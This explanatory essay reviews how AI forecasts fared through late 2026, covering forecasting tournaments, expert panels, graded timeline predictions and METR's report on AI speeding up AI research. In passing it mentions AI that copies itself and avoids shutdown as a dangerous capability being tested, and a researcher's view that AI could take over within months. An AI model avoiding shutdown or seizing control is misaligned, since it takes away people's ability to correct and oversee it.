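| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. They probably weren't independent, because language models improved much faster than people expected, which could explain all four.

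Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters from both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. FRI notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such simple assumptions tend to predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

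### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive method, which the institute tried in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists recommended the experts who made up the concerned group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

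Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not what changed their estimates. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the obstacle to agreement.

One of the best short-term cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which dominate public debate, were even weaker cruxes.

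The forecasters start far apart, which helps to explain this. Suppose a test can give an alarming result, which is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, or a reassuring result, which is ten times as likely if it won't as if it will.

| | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
| After the alarming result | 1.2% | 71% | 70 points |
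| After the reassuring result | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 points |

Both people treat the evidence identically, but the alarming result widens the gap between their estimates in percentage points. The skeptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 830 to reach 50%.

The groups agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. When FRI asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median forecasts were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450, so much of the dispute was about speed. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started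 from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

### A standing panel

In 2025, FRI began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is planned to run for three years and regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Claude helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. This suggests that the experts expected slower progress in mathematics, although an early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040.

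The best-known result from that report was partly a mistake. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave only a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had described the figure the same way. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. A panelist could be certain that the moderate scenario would get the most votes and still write 23% for the rapid one, expecting a minority to choose it. FRI corrected the report after readers pointed this out, as a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges.

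Critics also said three options were too few. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do much of the work of research assistants and software engineers, so anyone who expected less had no suitable answer. A defender replied that such people could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that the slow scenario received only 28%, which suggests that most panelists didn't find it too ambitious. The 28% is some evidence for this, but the options themselves may have influenced the answers. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers' median date for full automation was 2047 when they were asked about tasks and 2116 when they were asked about occupations. FRI could test how much its wording mattered by giving different panelists different versions of the question.

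In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated one of its first questions, which asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040. On the rating scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
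|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, while the gap between experts and the public grew slightly. These gaps compare averages on a scale whose levels are only ranked, so their sizes should be read with caution. Still, experts and superforecasters moved closer together on a long-range question about AI, which is rare.

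The same survey shows how quickly a short-range forecast can become outdated. Panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Grading Cotra, Greenblatt and *AI 2027*

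On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She had extended the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised the result in case progress had sped up. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

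Neither number can be scored properly, because in May METR stopped treating measurements above 16 hours as reliable. Cotra deserves some credit for foreseeing that METR might be unable to measure the best models by the end of the year. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026, which other forecasters told her seemed high. Full automation hasn't happened, but METR's November report makes her estimate look more reasonable.

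Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.7. Those estimates have a wide margin of error, so his forecast was probably too low but not clearly wrong.

He had already raised his other forecasts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he increased his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years, if the results were easy to check. The operating system that Anthropic's agents built in eight days is consistent with this, though one example can't establish a success rate. In an earlier post for Redwood Research,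 he had given only about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, a deadline that is now close.

*AI 2027* is harder to grade because its authors never presented it as their central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside it in April 2025, explained that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo had just moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028, and that some of his co-authors expected it later still. The scenario was meant to be faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

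The authors later compared the scenario with events and found that progress had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts points out that this average depended heavily on benchmark scores and data centers. The authors' estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80% of the prediction, and one of the authors replied that it had since overtaken it. By November, the same team had concluded that, according to METR's figures, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

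Only part of the increase from 17% to over 100% reflects real change. The rest reflects a difference in the information available to the forecasters, since the team estimated the first figure from public information and the second comes from METR's access to Anthropic.

### Forecasts of a plateau

Skeptics' forecasts should meet the same standard, but many are too vague to grade. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that language models will never scale up to AGI. He may be right, but without a date, the claim can't be proven wrong for a long time. In the discussion of *My AI predictions for 2027*, a skeptical post from 2025, an *AI 2027* author replied that if the writer only meant that powerful AI would come after 2027, the whole team agreed. He then asked by what date the writer thought a superhuman coder was 50% likely.

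More specific forecasts of a slowdown have done badly. Another reader of that post suggested that GPT-5 and Grok 4 might mark a return to a slower trend in time horizons. In the six months after GPT-5, the record time horizon more than tripled, whereas the old seven-month doubling time would have raised it by about 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 also appears to have passed the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' S-curve.

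Skeptics of rapid automation have a better record than skeptics of benchmark progress. For most of the period since April 2025, the evidence has favored forecasters who expected AI to speed up research less than *AI 2027* described. Until this autumn, a forecaster who expected models to improve quickly but change research slowly would have looked most accurate.

### What changed in November 2026

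On 5 November METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

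Kokotajlo's median has moved both earlier and later over the past two years. The table also draws on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| When he held the view | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
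| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that replaces a company's software engineers | Late 2029 |
| About three months later | AI that replaces a company's software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In August the team wrote that it felt somewhat more confident than before. Its most aggressive forecast at the time, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Such a surprise could mean that the team's model was wrong or that the measurement is. Suppose METR's method would report a speed-up that large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should then raise their estimate to 25% after seeing such a report. The team raised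 its estimate much further, partly because it had other evidence and partly because it now trusted its old model less.

The team used several methods to choose a new date. A straight-line extension of recent progress pointed to 2027, as did Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI. Extrapolating the productivity gains reported by staff gave mid-2028. Among the runs of the team's old model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but nearly all depend on data from one company.

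Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Her reasoning runs backward from the doubling:

- If compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
- Better methods need experiments as well as researchers' labor. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
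- Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain needed today is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Her result is close to the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, but it depends heavily on the second step. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor would have to increase about sixfold if it matters as much as experiments. The increase would have to be about fourfold if labor accounted for 70% of the improvement, and about 21-fold if it accounted for 30%.

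Other prominent forecasters also shortened their timelines. thezvi reports that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised his views. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better.

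Zvi himself hardly changed his forecast. He gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance, and worries that some people now treat the fastest scenario as the expected one. In his view, the news should have surprised no one, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months and Anthropic had quantified it six weeks earlier. He thinks anyone who could have guessed METR's findings should have changed their mind before METR reported them.

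He has a point, but an outside check is still useful. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so readers had some reason to discount its claims about its own progress. Someone who had given those claims half weight could reasonably change their view a good deal when METR broadly confirmed them.

Naam read the autumn's evidence the opposite way. He thinks the records of real work at OpenAI and Google contradict both *AI 2027* and the newer forecasts from its authors, and he urges forecasters to become "AI empiricists". He made little use of Anthropic's data because the company had not released records as detailed as OpenAI's. The two camps therefore rely mainly on data from different companies, and on different measures. METR estimated how fast models improve, while Naam estimated how long a task they can finish reliably.

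### Being right about tests and wrong about work

People who predicted AI's test scores well have not always predicted its effects well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent forecasts by September. The one that succeeded was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. A failed forecast can also be early rather than entirely wrong. For example, AI now writes a large majority of the code at Anthropic, whose chief executive made the forecast about code.

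Economic forecasts are modest even among people who take rapid AI progress seriously. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth. Even in a rapid-progress scenario, only the AI specialists forecast growth above 4% a year. One LEAP panelist predicted that thousands of bottlenecks would become visible only after AI had sped up everything around them.

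Most economic forecasts can't be checked yet because they concern 2030 or later, and the early evidence is mixed. Revenue at the leading companies has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only does well on tests. But revenue measures what customers pay for AI, and a company can pay long before it reorganizes its work enough to raise output.

### Has the range of opinion narrowed?

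Disagreement has narrowed in places. Few people who follow the field still expect benchmark scores to stall soon, and LEAP's experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on AI's importance. But opinion may be more divided than it was a year ago on when transformative AI will arrive. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert's answers imply about a 20% chance that the panel will recognize such a system by 2039. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a system at least as capable before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The panel answered before METR's report, so a later survey could show a smaller gap.

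Agreement among the people who revised their forecasts in November is also weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be. Most of them reacted to a single report whose most informative parts are secret. Several discuss their forecasts with one another, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her post. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers can be sensible, since they may know something, but it also lets one piece of evidence count several times.

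Opinions about catastrophe have barely converged. In 2026 the experts on LEAP put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The paper contrasts this with Amodei's estimate of 25% for human extinction within a few decades. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population, which is less severe than extinction, so the disagreement is wider than the difference between the percentages.

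Short-term indicators can settle a long-term dispute only if the two sides expect different short-term results. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the results could do little to show which side was right. When FRI scored the first results, it found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts put the probability of that at 9%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

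The dispute about timing has become much easier to settle because one side has committed itself to 2027. If companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, the case for a fast feedback loop will be considerably weaker. The AI Futures Project assumes there won't be a deliberate slowdown, so if one happens, its forecast will be harder to grade. Even a clear answer on timing would leave much of the argument about catastrophe open, because people could know when AI can do research without knowing whether they will be able to control it.

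AI may soon do much of this forecasting itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and FRI runs a dashboard of leading models' estimates of catastrophic risks. But about a year ago, FRI found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the probability of another. Disputes about AI policy depend on such questions, for example how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. The evidence of these systems' skill also comes from questions that resolve fairly soon, not from long-range estimates of risk.
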